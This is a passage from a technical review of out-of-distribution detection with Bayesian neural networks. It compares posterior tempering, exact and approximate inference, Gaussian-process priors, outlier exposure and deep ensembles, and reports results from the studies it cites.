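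The sweep does not show why a larger λ helped. The exact formula for linear regression implies that λ should not affect the ranking. In the networks tested, the nonlinear layers and the predicted noise could each make λ affect it. Training time could also explain the result. The widths start close to zero, and de Mathelin and colleagues recommend a large λ partly because it makes the widths grow faster. A run with a small λ may have done badly because its widths were still growing when training ended, even if its best solution would have ranked the inputs just as well.

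The wider distributions made predictions on familiar inputs worse. On the UCI problems with unfamiliar outer parts, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −0.61 for the mean-field network and −0.33 for MaxWEnt-SVD. MaxWEnt-SVD's prediction intervals were on average more than 50 times as wide as a deep ensemble's. A few extreme cases probably account for most of that average, since the intervals still contained only 75% of the true values, compared with 58% for the mean-field network.

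De Mathelin and colleagues avoid the trade-off by using two versions of the same distribution. The full version detects unfamiliar inputs. For inputs that pass, the prediction comes from a second version, which limits how far each sampled weight can move from its mean. On the same UCI problems, this second version brought the negative log-likelihood down to −0.71. This requires a second set of network runs for each input. The same idea would work with temperature, since a user could detect unfamiliar inputs at one T and predict at another.

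They had not yet extended the SVD to convolutional layers, so on image classification they tested only the version without it. Among more than thirty methods, it came second at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and eighth at detecting very different ones. Its results on the similar images were close to those of a deep ensemble. Because λ was fixed at 10, the benchmark cannot show how much the weight contributed.

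### How far the results agree

Networks with a narrower weight distribution detected unfamiliar inputs less well in the small classifiers of Fortuin and colleagues and the traffic-camera regressions of de Mathelin and colleagues. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was the exception. Performance fell above T = 1 in Fortuin and colleagues' study, while in de Mathelin and colleagues' study, raising λ kept improving it until training became unstable. These findings may not conflict, because T and λ are not on comparable scales, and a λ of 100 could still correspond to a temperature below 1.

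*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) gives indirect evidence about the effect of width. It compares deep ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary network is equivalent to a Bayesian one whose distribution over weights has zero width. In ensembles of 10 or 20, Bayesian members gave a higher AUROC but worse predictions on familiar inputs, the same trade-off that de Mathelin and colleagues found. In smaller ensembles, Bayesian members improved both. But the best method for detection varied with the dataset and the network. On QM9, a dataset of molecules, ensembles built from averages of weights collected during training did better than ensembles that also sampled around those averages.

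The effect of changing the sampler can look like an effect of temperature. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, used five samplers to train ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, and scored inputs by predictive entropy. With house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the samplers' average AUROC ranged from 0.745 to 0.832. Their own sampler, which did best, writes each weight matrix as a product of several matrices during training, which lets it move further between samples at the same temperature. For one of the standard samplers, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.051 across repeated runs. In a temperature sweep with one run per setting, variation of this size could easily look like an effect of T.

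Few studies vary the weight while holding everything else fixed, partly because such experiments take a lot of computation. The main experiments of Fortuin and colleagues took about 10,000 hours on graphics processors. Most comparisons of Bayesian detectors vary the inference method or the score and use one weight throughout. Even fewer studies examine the difference between β and T. In the two-weight example, lowering β improved detection by the exact posterior, while lowering T had no effect. Fortuin and colleagues varied T with a good sampler but varied β only with a mean-field approximation, so their experiments cannot show whether the same difference appears in a neural network.

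## Would the exact posterior be a good detector?

In the two-weight example, the exact posterior could tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones and the mean-field approximation could not, which suggests that better inference would produce better detectors. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) dispute this in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, and D'Angelo and Henning develop the argument at greater length. They hold that Bayes' rule alone does not tie uncertainty to the distribution of the inputs, p(x). Any link depends on the prior over functions, which comes from both the network's architecture and the prior over its weights.

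### Two hypotheses

Suppose a model contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input, and g generated the data. With enough data from any one region, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on g, so the epistemic uncertainty nearly disappears at every input, including those far from the data.

For example, let g(x) = 1 and h(x) = −1 everywhere, with equal prior probabilities and a noise variance of 1. After ten measurements that average 1, the probability of h is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, and the variance of the sampled predictions is close to zero at every x. Setting β = 10 raises the probability of h to 0.12 and the variance to 0.42, but the variance is still the same at every x, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. If the gap between g and h varied with x, the variance would be largest where the gap is widest, which need not be where the data are missing. Changing β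 would not change how the variance ranks the inputs.

This example shows that Bayesian inference does not always give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. It does not show that neural networks have the same problem, because they can represent a vast number of functions, many of which can fit a finite dataset. D'Angelo and Henning accept this, but ask whether that flexibility is enough to produce high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. To prevent approximations from affecting the answer, they needed networks for which inference is exact.

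### Infinitely wide networks

If the prior variance of the weights shrinks in proportion to the width of the layers, an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs, and the activation function and depth of the network determine its form. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior variance of the function at an input x is exactly

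v(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ bᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

The first term is the prior variance at x. The sum is the amount by which the training inputs xᵢ reduce it. The coefficients bᵢ depend on the inputs and the noise level but not on the labels.

The RBF kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is a length scale. It gives a prior variance of 1 everywhere, and each training input reduces the variance only near itself. The sum therefore resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates p(x) by placing a small bump on each training input. The uncertainty is roughly a constant minus p(x), which is what a detector needs.

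The kernel of a ReLU network behaves differently. For one hidden layer, one input feature and unit variances, it is

k(x, x′) = 1 + √((1 + x²)(1 + x′²)) × (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π)

where θ is the angle between the vectors (1, x) and (1, x′). The prior variance is 1.5 + x²/2, so the network is more uncertain about large inputs before it has seen any data. The table shows the variance before and after one measurement at x = 10, with ℓ = 1 and a noise variance of 0.02.

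| Input x | RBF, before | RBF, after | ReLU, before | ReLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| 10 (measured) | 1 | 0.02 | 51.5 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 201.5 | 1.53 |

With the ReLU kernel, the measurement at 10 removes more than 99% of the variance at 20, because the two inputs lie in almost the same direction. The measured input still has the lowest variance here, but the variance elsewhere no longer depends simply on distance from the data.

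This fails with other data. D'Angelo and Henning drew training inputs from two concentric rings, so the hole in the middle and the gap between the rings were both out-of-distribution. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in both places, but the ReLU networks did not. The ReLU networks fitted the training task well, so their good predictions did not reveal the problem.

D'Angelo and Henning sampled networks of finite width with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small two-dimensional problems. Even at moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the matching Gaussian process. When they gave the weights a fixed prior variance instead of one that shrinks with width, the same network still fitted the data well, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different.

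Some architectures have kernels close to the RBF kernel. A hidden layer with cosine activations has a kernel of nearly the same form, and its uncertainty looked the same in two dimensions. A network of bell-shaped units also works near the data, but its uncertainty fades far from the origin, where none of its units respond.

### The same kernels on images

The advantage of the RBF kernel did not carry over to images. In their supplement, D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell two MNIST digits apart, such as 0 and 1, using 1,000 images per pair. They treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 to keep inference exact. The unfamiliar inputs were the other eight digits or images of clothing.

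| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, ℓ = 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, ℓ = 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, ℓ = 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel detected clothing at least as well as any of the RBF kernels and was close to the best on digits. D'Angelo and Henning explain that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some familiar test images were, so no length scale could separate all the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones.

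These results weaken both the case against ReLU networks and the case for RBF kernels. An AUROC of 0.995 is very good, although theory gives no reason to expect it. The low-dimensional examples show that exact inference does not guarantee detection, but they are a poor guide to which network will best detect unfamiliar photographs.

D'Angelo and Henning also suggest searching for the inputs where the model is most certain and checking whether they look like the training data. This test needs no unfamiliar dataset. For the ReLU kernel on digits, the most certain points in the two-dimensional slices they examined barely looked like digits. A model can therefore have a high AUROC on clothing and still make confident predictions on images that no one thought to test.

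### Does good generalisation conflict with detection?

A prior that helps a model generalise can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted points from a sine wave with two kernels, an RBF kernel and one that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had a lower average test error (0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel) and a higher evidence p(D). But the uncertainty of its predictions stayed low far outside the range of the training inputs, because one period of a periodic function determines the rest.

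They connect this to a bound on prediction error whose objective has the same form as the free energy. A prior concentrated on functions similar to the true one keeps the complexity term small. But disagreement away from the data requires a prior that spreads its probability over functions that behave in many different ways there.

The conflict exists only if the aim is to detect improbable inputs. If the function is periodic, the confident predictions outside the training range are correct, and a user who wants a warning only when the prediction may be wrong needs no warning there. The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but not that they usually do, because it is a single toy problem and the test errors varied enough between runs for their ranges to overlap.

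### The closest approach to the exact posterior

For realistic networks, the best evidence comes from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study by Izmailov and colleagues, which needed 512 processors and about an hour per sample. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a CNN-LSTM on IMDB film reviews, and small networks on five UCI regression datasets. For CIFAR-10, they ran three chains at T = 1 on 40,960 training photographs without augmentation, with 70,248 gradient steps per sample.

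No test can prove that the chains reached the exact posterior. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a common check of whether the chains agree, but some individual weights clearly failed it. Since predictions matter more than weights here, the chains still give the best available approximation of the posterior.

Using one minus its confidence as the score, the sampler's ensemble detected CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUROC of 0.857 and house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881. A deep ensemble of 50 networks reached 0.853 on both. The sampler used 2,000 times as much computation as the deep ensemble. The Mahalanobis method, a specialised detector that measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, reached 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on house numbers.

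So a close approximation to the posterior detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than a deep ensemble but was far from perfect. The experiment did not test the conjecture directly, because confidence reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Izmailov and colleagues also found that, for some familiar test photographs, some sampled networks gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others near 0. Averaging made the ensemble's predictions accurate and well calibrated, but a detector based on disagreement would flag those photographs as unfamiliar.

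### Corrupted photographs

The surprise came when Izmailov and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs altered by 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of intensity. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Original photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% |
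| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The method closest to the exact posterior was the most accurate on the original photographs and the least accurate on corrupted ones. The variants of Langevin dynamics whose predictions best matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the original photographs were also less robust than the plain version. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior badly.

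D'Angelo and Henning similarly note that researchers often present a high AUROC as evidence that a new inference method is close to the true posterior, which makes sense only if the true posterior is itself a good detector on that problem. The practice continues in *probly* (2026), which describes OOD detection as a standard task for evaluating uncertainty, mostly as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, and cites low AUROCs on ImageNet as evidence that one family of methods does not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. A low AUROC is a good reason not to use a method as a detector, but a weaker reason to think its inference is wrong.

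### Temperature tests

Izmailov and colleagues also used their sampler to test for the cold posterior effect. On the film reviews, they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood, although lower temperatures slightly improved the ECE.

For CIFAR-10, they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without data augmentation, and with either batch normalisation or filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately.

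| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped when the data were augmented and hurt when they were not, regardless of normalisation. These runs used Langevin dynamics because the random copies made by augmentation would interfere with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. None of the temperature tests measured OOD detection, so the effect of T on detection by a near-exact posterior of this size remains unknown.

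### Why averaging fails on corrupted inputs

A follow-up study, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), traces the weakness to weights that the training data do not constrain. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are black (value zero) in every training image, so the first-layer weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero and have no effect on the likelihood. If the weights are independent under the prior, the posterior of each such weight is exactly its prior. Each sampled network therefore has random values for these weights, whereas ordinary training with weight decay pulls them to zero.

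Now suppose noise gives 100 of these pixels a value of 0.5, and each weight has the prior N(0, 1). The input to a hidden unit changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. A ReLU unit whose input would otherwise be 0 now outputs 2.0 on average, because the ReLU removes the negative values that would have cancelled the positive ones. Averaging over more networks therefore does not remove the error. The noise in those pixels does not affect an ordinary network.

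The result extends beyond black pixels to any weighted sum of input features that is constant across the training set. The weights in that direction keep their prior distribution, and the average prediction changes when a new input breaks the pattern. Convolutional layers have the same weakness when the pattern lies within small patches of an image. The follow-up study confirmed on MNIST that sampled weights in such directions matched the prior almost exactly. It also explains that deep ensembles are more robust because each member's weights are near zero in those directions.

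Likelihood tempering cannot help, because it leaves these free weights at their full prior width, but a cold posterior narrows them. In the first study, a fully connected MNIST network sampled at T = 0.001 was about as robust to noise as an ordinary one. In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues tested T = 0.01 more widely. It helped with some kinds of noise but lowered accuracy on MNIST images with altered brightness or added stripes, and on average it gave little benefit.

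The same free weights may help detection. In the two-weight example, the exact posterior could recognise unfamiliar inputs because the direction across the data kept its full prior variance. Random weights on unused pixels make the sampled networks disagree about a noisy digit, which correctly signals that the image is unusual. They also ruin the prediction, which a user may have wanted to keep. Results on corrupted images therefore count against the posterior as a predictor under covariate shift, but not necessarily as a detector.

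This difference also complicates the remedy. Izmailov and colleagues propose a first-layer prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior made Bayesian networks about as robust as deep ensembles in several tests, though not on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast. But it removes disagreement in those directions, so it could make unfamiliar inputs that differ along them harder to detect. The study measured only accuracy, so whether this happens is an open question.

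### Confidence far from the data

A more favourable result concerns the theorem of Hein and colleagues, by which an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes fully confident as an input is scaled up. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents this in the two-class case. If the logit has mean m and variance v across the sampled networks, the average probability of the first class is approximately

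σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Scaling an input by a large number δ multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation of the logit by about δ. Their ratio levels off, so the confidence approaches a limit below 1.

Making only the last layer Bayesian is enough to keep the limit below 1. If that layer's weights have mean vector μ, and λ is their smallest variance in any direction, the limit is at most σ(‖μ‖/√(πλ/8)). For a single weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, this bound is 0.96. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is only about 10⁻¹⁴ below 1. Cooling the Gaussian to T = 0.01 would reduce its standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so a cold enough posterior satisfies the theorem but is, in practice, as overconfident as an ordinary network.

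The theorem is also limited to two classes and relies on the approximation above. It assumes a Gaussian weight distribution, so it describes common approximations rather than the exact posterior. Like the theorem of Hein and colleagues, it concerns inputs scaled far beyond the range of real pixels.

The experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues reflect this. They applied Laplace approximations to trained networks and chose the prior variance partly by its effect on images of random noise, which is a mild form of tuning on outliers. For CIFAR-10 networks and noise scaled up 2,000 times, the AUROC rose from 0.109 for the ordinary network to 1.000 with a Bayesian last layer. For networks trained on house numbers, it rose only from 0.958 to 0.964, and two approximations that covered all the layers did slightly worse than the ordinary network. For MNIST networks, the last-layer method failed on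 scaled-up noise, with an average confidence of 99.9% and an AUROC of 0.096.

A second paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, addresses the problem that the confidence still has a limit above chance. It adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the origin, which corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU units. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, so the confidence falls towards an equal probability for every class. In the one-weight example, an added variance of δ³/3 lowers the confidence at δ = 100 from 0.96 to 0.63.

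This fix works on an already trained network and barely changes predictions near the data. But when it is applied to raw inputs, it responds to their distance from the origin, and an unfamiliar photograph may be no farther from the origin than a familiar one. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply it to the network's internal features. Toure and Stephens still caution that overconfidence can undermine uncertainty scores in ReLU classifiers.

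### Priors on functions

If the prior over functions determines how a posterior behaves away from the data, one could choose that prior directly. For example, one could choose a prior whose functions vary like those of an RBF Gaussian process, and then either adjust the prior over weights to approximate it or replace the complexity term with a divergence between distributions over functions.

*Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) uses the second approach. The method compares the network with a Gaussian process at a sample of inputs called measurement points. On regression datasets, it had the best average rank for OOD detection among the methods compared, including mean-field variational inference. On images, it also did much better than the other methods when the measurement points were Japanese characters, but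 the result depended heavily on the choice of points.

D'Angelo and Henning had anticipated this difficulty. Such methods enforce the desired prior only on a chosen set of inputs. In D'Angelo and Henning's example, a network's weight prior approximates a Gaussian process on one interval but departs from it outside. Making the network uncertain about unfamiliar inputs requires including such inputs in the set, which is close to training on outliers. The method may still help with unfamiliar inputs that resemble the chosen ones, but there is no guarantee for the rest.

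Architecture also matters. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports OOD tests of a method that tunes the prior over weights so that the network imitates a Gaussian process. With Gaussian weight priors, extra hidden layers generally improved the results for tanh networks and worsened them for ReLU networks. With a more flexible family of priors, deep networks often did much worse than those with one or two hidden layers.

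It is also unclear how to find a good prior over functions of images. *FSP-Laplace* (2024), which combines Gaussian process priors with a Laplace approximation, improved results on images but performs best on scientific data, where experts can state in advance how smooth or periodic a function should be.

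## What works better than the free energy alone?

The free energy has no term for calibration and none for unfamiliar inputs, so changing β affects both only indirectly. Huang and colleagues add a term for each. Their training objective is

F(q) + λ Cal(q) + γ Out(q)

where Cal(q) penalises miscalibration on the training data and Out(q) penalises confidence on outliers, a set of unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. The positive numbers λ and γ set the strength of the two penalties. After training, a small second network, the selector, decides which inputs the classifier should answer at all.

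### The calibration penalty

The ECE makes a poor penalty because it sorts predictions into bins, and a tiny change in the weights can move a prediction abruptly from one bin to the next. Huang and colleagues use a measure that replaces the bins with a kernel, a function of how close two confidences are. Let rᵢ be a network's confidence on training example i, and let cᵢ be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The basic version, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), is

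MMCE = √[ (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ) ], where k(rᵢ, rⱼ) = exp(−|rᵢ − rⱼ|/0.4)

If all the confidences are equal, this is the gap between accuracy and confidence. For ten predictions at confidence 0.9, it is 0 if nine are correct and 0.4 if five are. Cal(q) is the average of this error over networks drawn from q. The program estimates that average from one draw per training step.

The experiments use a weighted version that averages over wrong and correct answers separately, so a few errors count as much as thousands of correct answers. This version is not zero for a perfectly calibrated network. In the example with nine correct answers out of ten, it is 0.8, and lowering every confidence would reduce it. Part of its effect is therefore to lower confidence in general, which helps if the network is overconfident.

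### The outlier penalty

For outliers u₁, u₂ and so on, the second penalty is

Out(q) = −E_q[ Σᵢ Σ_y log p(y | uᵢ, w) ]

where y runs over all the classes. This treats each outlier as if it appeared in the training set once with every possible label. With two classes, an outlier adds 1.39 to the penalty if the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, and 4.62 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The penalty is smallest when every class gets the same probability. Training on outliers in this way is widely known as outlier exposure.

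The outlier penalty applies to each sampled network separately and is lowest when they all make the same uniform prediction. The mutual information is then zero, as in pair B of the earlier example. The penalty is therefore not based on the conjecture that the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. A detector trained this way has to rely on low confidence, and a score based on disagreement could get worse.

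### Declining to answer

Because outlier training can make a classifier too cautious about familiar photographs, the selector looks for inputs on which the stated confidence is likely to be wrong. It receives the ensemble's confidence and four scores for how far the input's internal features lie from those of the training examples. Two of these scores are a kernel density estimate and the distance to the k-th nearest training example. The selector returns a number g between 0 and 1, and training on held-out familiar photographs minimises

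√[ Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) gᵢ gⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) ] − η Σᵢ log gᵢ

The first part is the calibration error with each example weighted by g. A selector that declined everything would make this part zero, and the logarithm prevents this. The classifier answers only if g is above a threshold, which the user can raise to decline more inputs.

This is selective calibration, which differs from the more common practice of declining low-confidence inputs. The selector can accept an answer with confidence 0.3 if such answers are right 30% of the time, but it should decline one with confidence 0.9 if such answers are right only 60% of the time.

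### A different measure of detection

Huang and colleagues measure detection by comparing the distribution of confidence on familiar inputs, p_in(r), with the distribution on unfamiliar ones, p_out(r). The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ ∫ |p_in(r) − p_out(r)| dr

and the detection probability is (1 + TV)/2. This is the share of inputs that the best possible rule based on confidence would classify correctly as familiar or unfamiliar, if both kinds were equally common. It is 0.5 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

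Suppose 10% of familiar inputs get low confidence, 20% medium and 70% high. For unfamiliar inputs, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. Then TV is ½(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5, and the detection probability is 0.75. The same distributions give an AUROC of 0.785, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

The detection probability can also be high when the AUROC is low. If every unfamiliar input got a higher confidence than every familiar one, the AUROC would be 0 but the detection probability would be 1, because the best rule would flag the confident predictions as unfamiliar. Finding that rule requires knowing how the classifier behaves on the unfamiliar inputs, which a user normally doesn't know.

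### The CIFAR-100 experiment

The familiar images were CIFAR-100 photographs. The unfamiliar ones came from TinyImageNet, a 200-class photograph set, and were resized to match. Huang and colleagues trained ordinary and Bayesian versions of WideResNet-40-2, a 40-layer image classifier. The Bayesian version used a mean-field Gaussian distribution with β = 0.00035 and averaged the predictions of 20 sampled networks.

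Without either penalty, the Bayesian network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, better calibrated and better at detecting unfamiliar images. But its confidence on those images was still spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so it made confident predictions for many of them.

The calibration penalty cut the ECE by more than 20% for the ordinary network and by 50% for the Bayesian one. Huang and colleagues had chosen λ to give the lowest ECE on held-out data without losing more than 1.5% in accuracy. Raising λ improved the ECE but did not reliably improve detection, and this was clearest for the Bayesian network.

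Outlier training continued the training of the finished networks for ten more short rounds with 6,000 TinyImageNet images, each used about 30 times. The detection probability rose to nearly 1 for both ordinary and Bayesian networks, so the improvement came from the outliers and did not require a distribution over weights. The Bayesian network was more accurate at any given level of detection. Adding the calibration penalty as well improved its ECE but lowered that accuracy.

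With the selector, the full method beat the same method without the calibration penalty on accuracy, ECE and detection, but only when it declined at least about half of the familiar photographs. Huang and colleagues report that at this level the full method improved on an ordinary network by 25% in accuracy, 20% in ECE and 50% in detection probability. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the ordinary network's detection probability was at most 0.67. If the 20% improvement in ECE is relative, the full method was less well calibrated than the Bayesian network with the calibration penalty alone, whose ECE was less than half that of the ordinary network.

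Declining half the familiar inputs is a major drawback. If declined inputs go to a human, the false alarm rate is 50%, compared with 5% for detectors measured by FPR@95. Almost any classifier also becomes more accurate if it can skip harder cases. The method needed to decline fewer familiar inputs on an easier problem. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) tested it with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes, as the unfamiliar data. When the method answered 70% of the familiar photographs, its accuracy was about 99%, its ECE was below 1% and its detection probability was nearly 1.

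The thesis also reports storage and computation. The ordinary network has 2.25 million weights and takes 0.3 billion operations per image. The Bayesian network stores 4.5 million numbers and takes 0.34 billion operations for each sampled network, or 6.8 billion for all 20. A deep ensemble of five ordinary networks would store more, 11.25 million weights, but take only 1.5 billion operations. The selector itself adds almost nothing, not counting the four feature scores, some of which compare each input with the training examples. Huang and colleagues did not include a deep ensemble in their comparison.

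### When the test outliers are familiar too

The 4,000 outliers in the test were new to the networks, but they came from TinyImageNet, the same dataset as the 6,000 outliers used in training. They were unfamiliar only in that they were not CIFAR-100 photographs. A network can do well on such a test by learning what TinyImageNet images have in common, including any traces left by the resizing.

There is reason to suspect that this happened, because both datasets contain some of the same kinds of object, such as elephants, and Huang and colleagues chose their outliers at random. A classifier that separates the two datasets almost perfectly must be telling many TinyImageNet elephants from CIFAR-100 elephants, and it can't do that by recognising new kinds of object. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the rules of the OpenOOD benchmark, which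 reduces this problem by excluding some images whose content overlaps with the familiar classes.

The result shows that users can train a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs if they know what those inputs will look like and can collect examples. The experiment does not test inputs that nobody foresaw.

### Outlier exposure on unseen datasets

It is fairer to train on one set of outliers and measure detection on others. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig did this in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) to find out why Bayesian networks often do worse at detection than the best non-Bayesian methods. They suspected that the non-Bayesian methods' advantage came simply from training on outliers.

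They tried four ways of bringing outliers into Bayesian inference:

- adding a "none of these" class and giving every outlier that label;
- giving each outlier a soft label that divides the probability equally among the classes, with a likelihood suited to soft labels for all the data;
- using soft labels for the outliers only;
- counting each outlier once with every label, as in Out(q).

The extra class worked best overall and needs no change to the likelihood. Soft labels for all the data worked well on digits and clothing but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about four points, because the likelihood for soft labels fails when a label gives some classes a probability of zero.

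The training outliers were small versions of ImageNet photographs, and each test used six datasets that the networks had not seen. The variational network was Bayesian only in its last layer. The cyclical sampler is a version of Langevin dynamics with momentum. All figures are percentages:

| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: FPR@95 | CIFAR-10: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
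| Ordinary network | 76.7 | 14.3 | 81.0 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary network, outlier exposure | 76.7 | 15.0 | 54.0 | 22.8 |
| Variational | 75.4 | 8.3 | 77.6 | 36.5 |
| Variational, extra class | 74.1 | 10.7 | 49.9 | 28.0 |
| Laplace | 76.6 | 8.3 | 81.3 | 53.6 |
| Laplace, extra class | 76.2 | 6.1 | 47.4 | 20.1 |
| Cyclical sampler | – | 4.0 | 81.0 | 60.3 |
| Cyclical sampler, extra class | – | 2.4 | 43.0 | 25.0 |
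| Deep ensemble | 80.0 | 1.9 | 73.3 | 32.3 |
| Deep ensemble, extra class | – | 1.7 | 44.4 | 17.0 |

On CIFAR-100, training on outliers made far more difference than the method of inference. It reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed without a warning from between 73% and 81% to between 43% and 54%. The deep ensemble improved less than the Laplace approximation and the cyclical sampler did.

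The Bayesian part's contribution to detection is less clear. The table has no single ordinary network with the extra class, so the Laplace approximation's lead over outlier exposure might come from the class alone. When both used the same outlier penalty, their results were nearly the same, at 53.9% against 54.0% on CIFAR-100 and 23.3% against 22.8% on CIFAR-10. The Laplace approximation did improve calibration, with an ECE of 8.8% against 13.2% on CIFAR-10.

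Even the best of these detectors had an FPR@95 of 47.4% on CIFAR-100, so it missed nearly half of the unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, it classifies about 74% of them correctly at that threshold. Other thresholds may do somewhat better, but 74% is far below the near-perfect figure that Huang and colleagues obtained with outliers from a single dataset.

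The choice of outliers matters too. When Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the ImageNet photographs with scrambled and blurred copies of the training images, the Laplace approximation with the extra class still improved on the plain version, but its FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 64.5%. With house numbers as the familiar data, combining soft labels for all the data with scrambled outliers raised the FPR@95 from 17.1% to 93.7%. Kristiadi and colleagues also point out that it is unclear where suitable outliers would come from for specialised problems such as medical images.

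Outlier training roughly doubles the size of each minibatch but adds almost no computation at prediction time. Anyone who has a reasonable collection of outliers should probably use them before trying to improve the posterior.

### Deep ensembles

In the comparison above, the deep ensemble had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 and, without outliers, the lowest ECE and FPR@95. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes deep ensembles as the empirical state of the art for large models, though training and storing them takes significant resources.

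In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025, revised 2026), Farris, Artrith and colleagues made a detailed comparison outside image classification, using networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. They compared an ensemble of five networks with two kinds of variational network, one mean-field and one "radial", in which a shared random number scales the noise in all the weights together. The data were 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide and QM7, a set of 7,165 small organic molecules. They tuned the variational networks' assumed noise level, which in regression has much the same effect as tuning β.

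| Training data | Measure | Deep ensemble | Mean-field | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all | Mean error (meV per atom) | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| | Correlation of uncertainty with error | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Titanium dioxide, 20% | Mean error (meV per atom) | 35 | 54 | 77 |
| | Calibration error | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| | Correlation of uncertainty with error | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
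| QM7 | Mean error (meV per atom) | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| | Correlation of uncertainty with error | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The ensemble had the lowest mean error on all three. Farris and colleagues' figures show that the radial network was better calibrated than the ensemble on titanium dioxide, although they conclude that the ensemble was the best calibrated. The correlation between uncertainty and error matters most to someone who wants a warning of inaccurate predictions. The ensemble's correlation was clearly the highest with little data and on the varied molecules, and about the same as the mean-field network's on the full titanium dioxide set.

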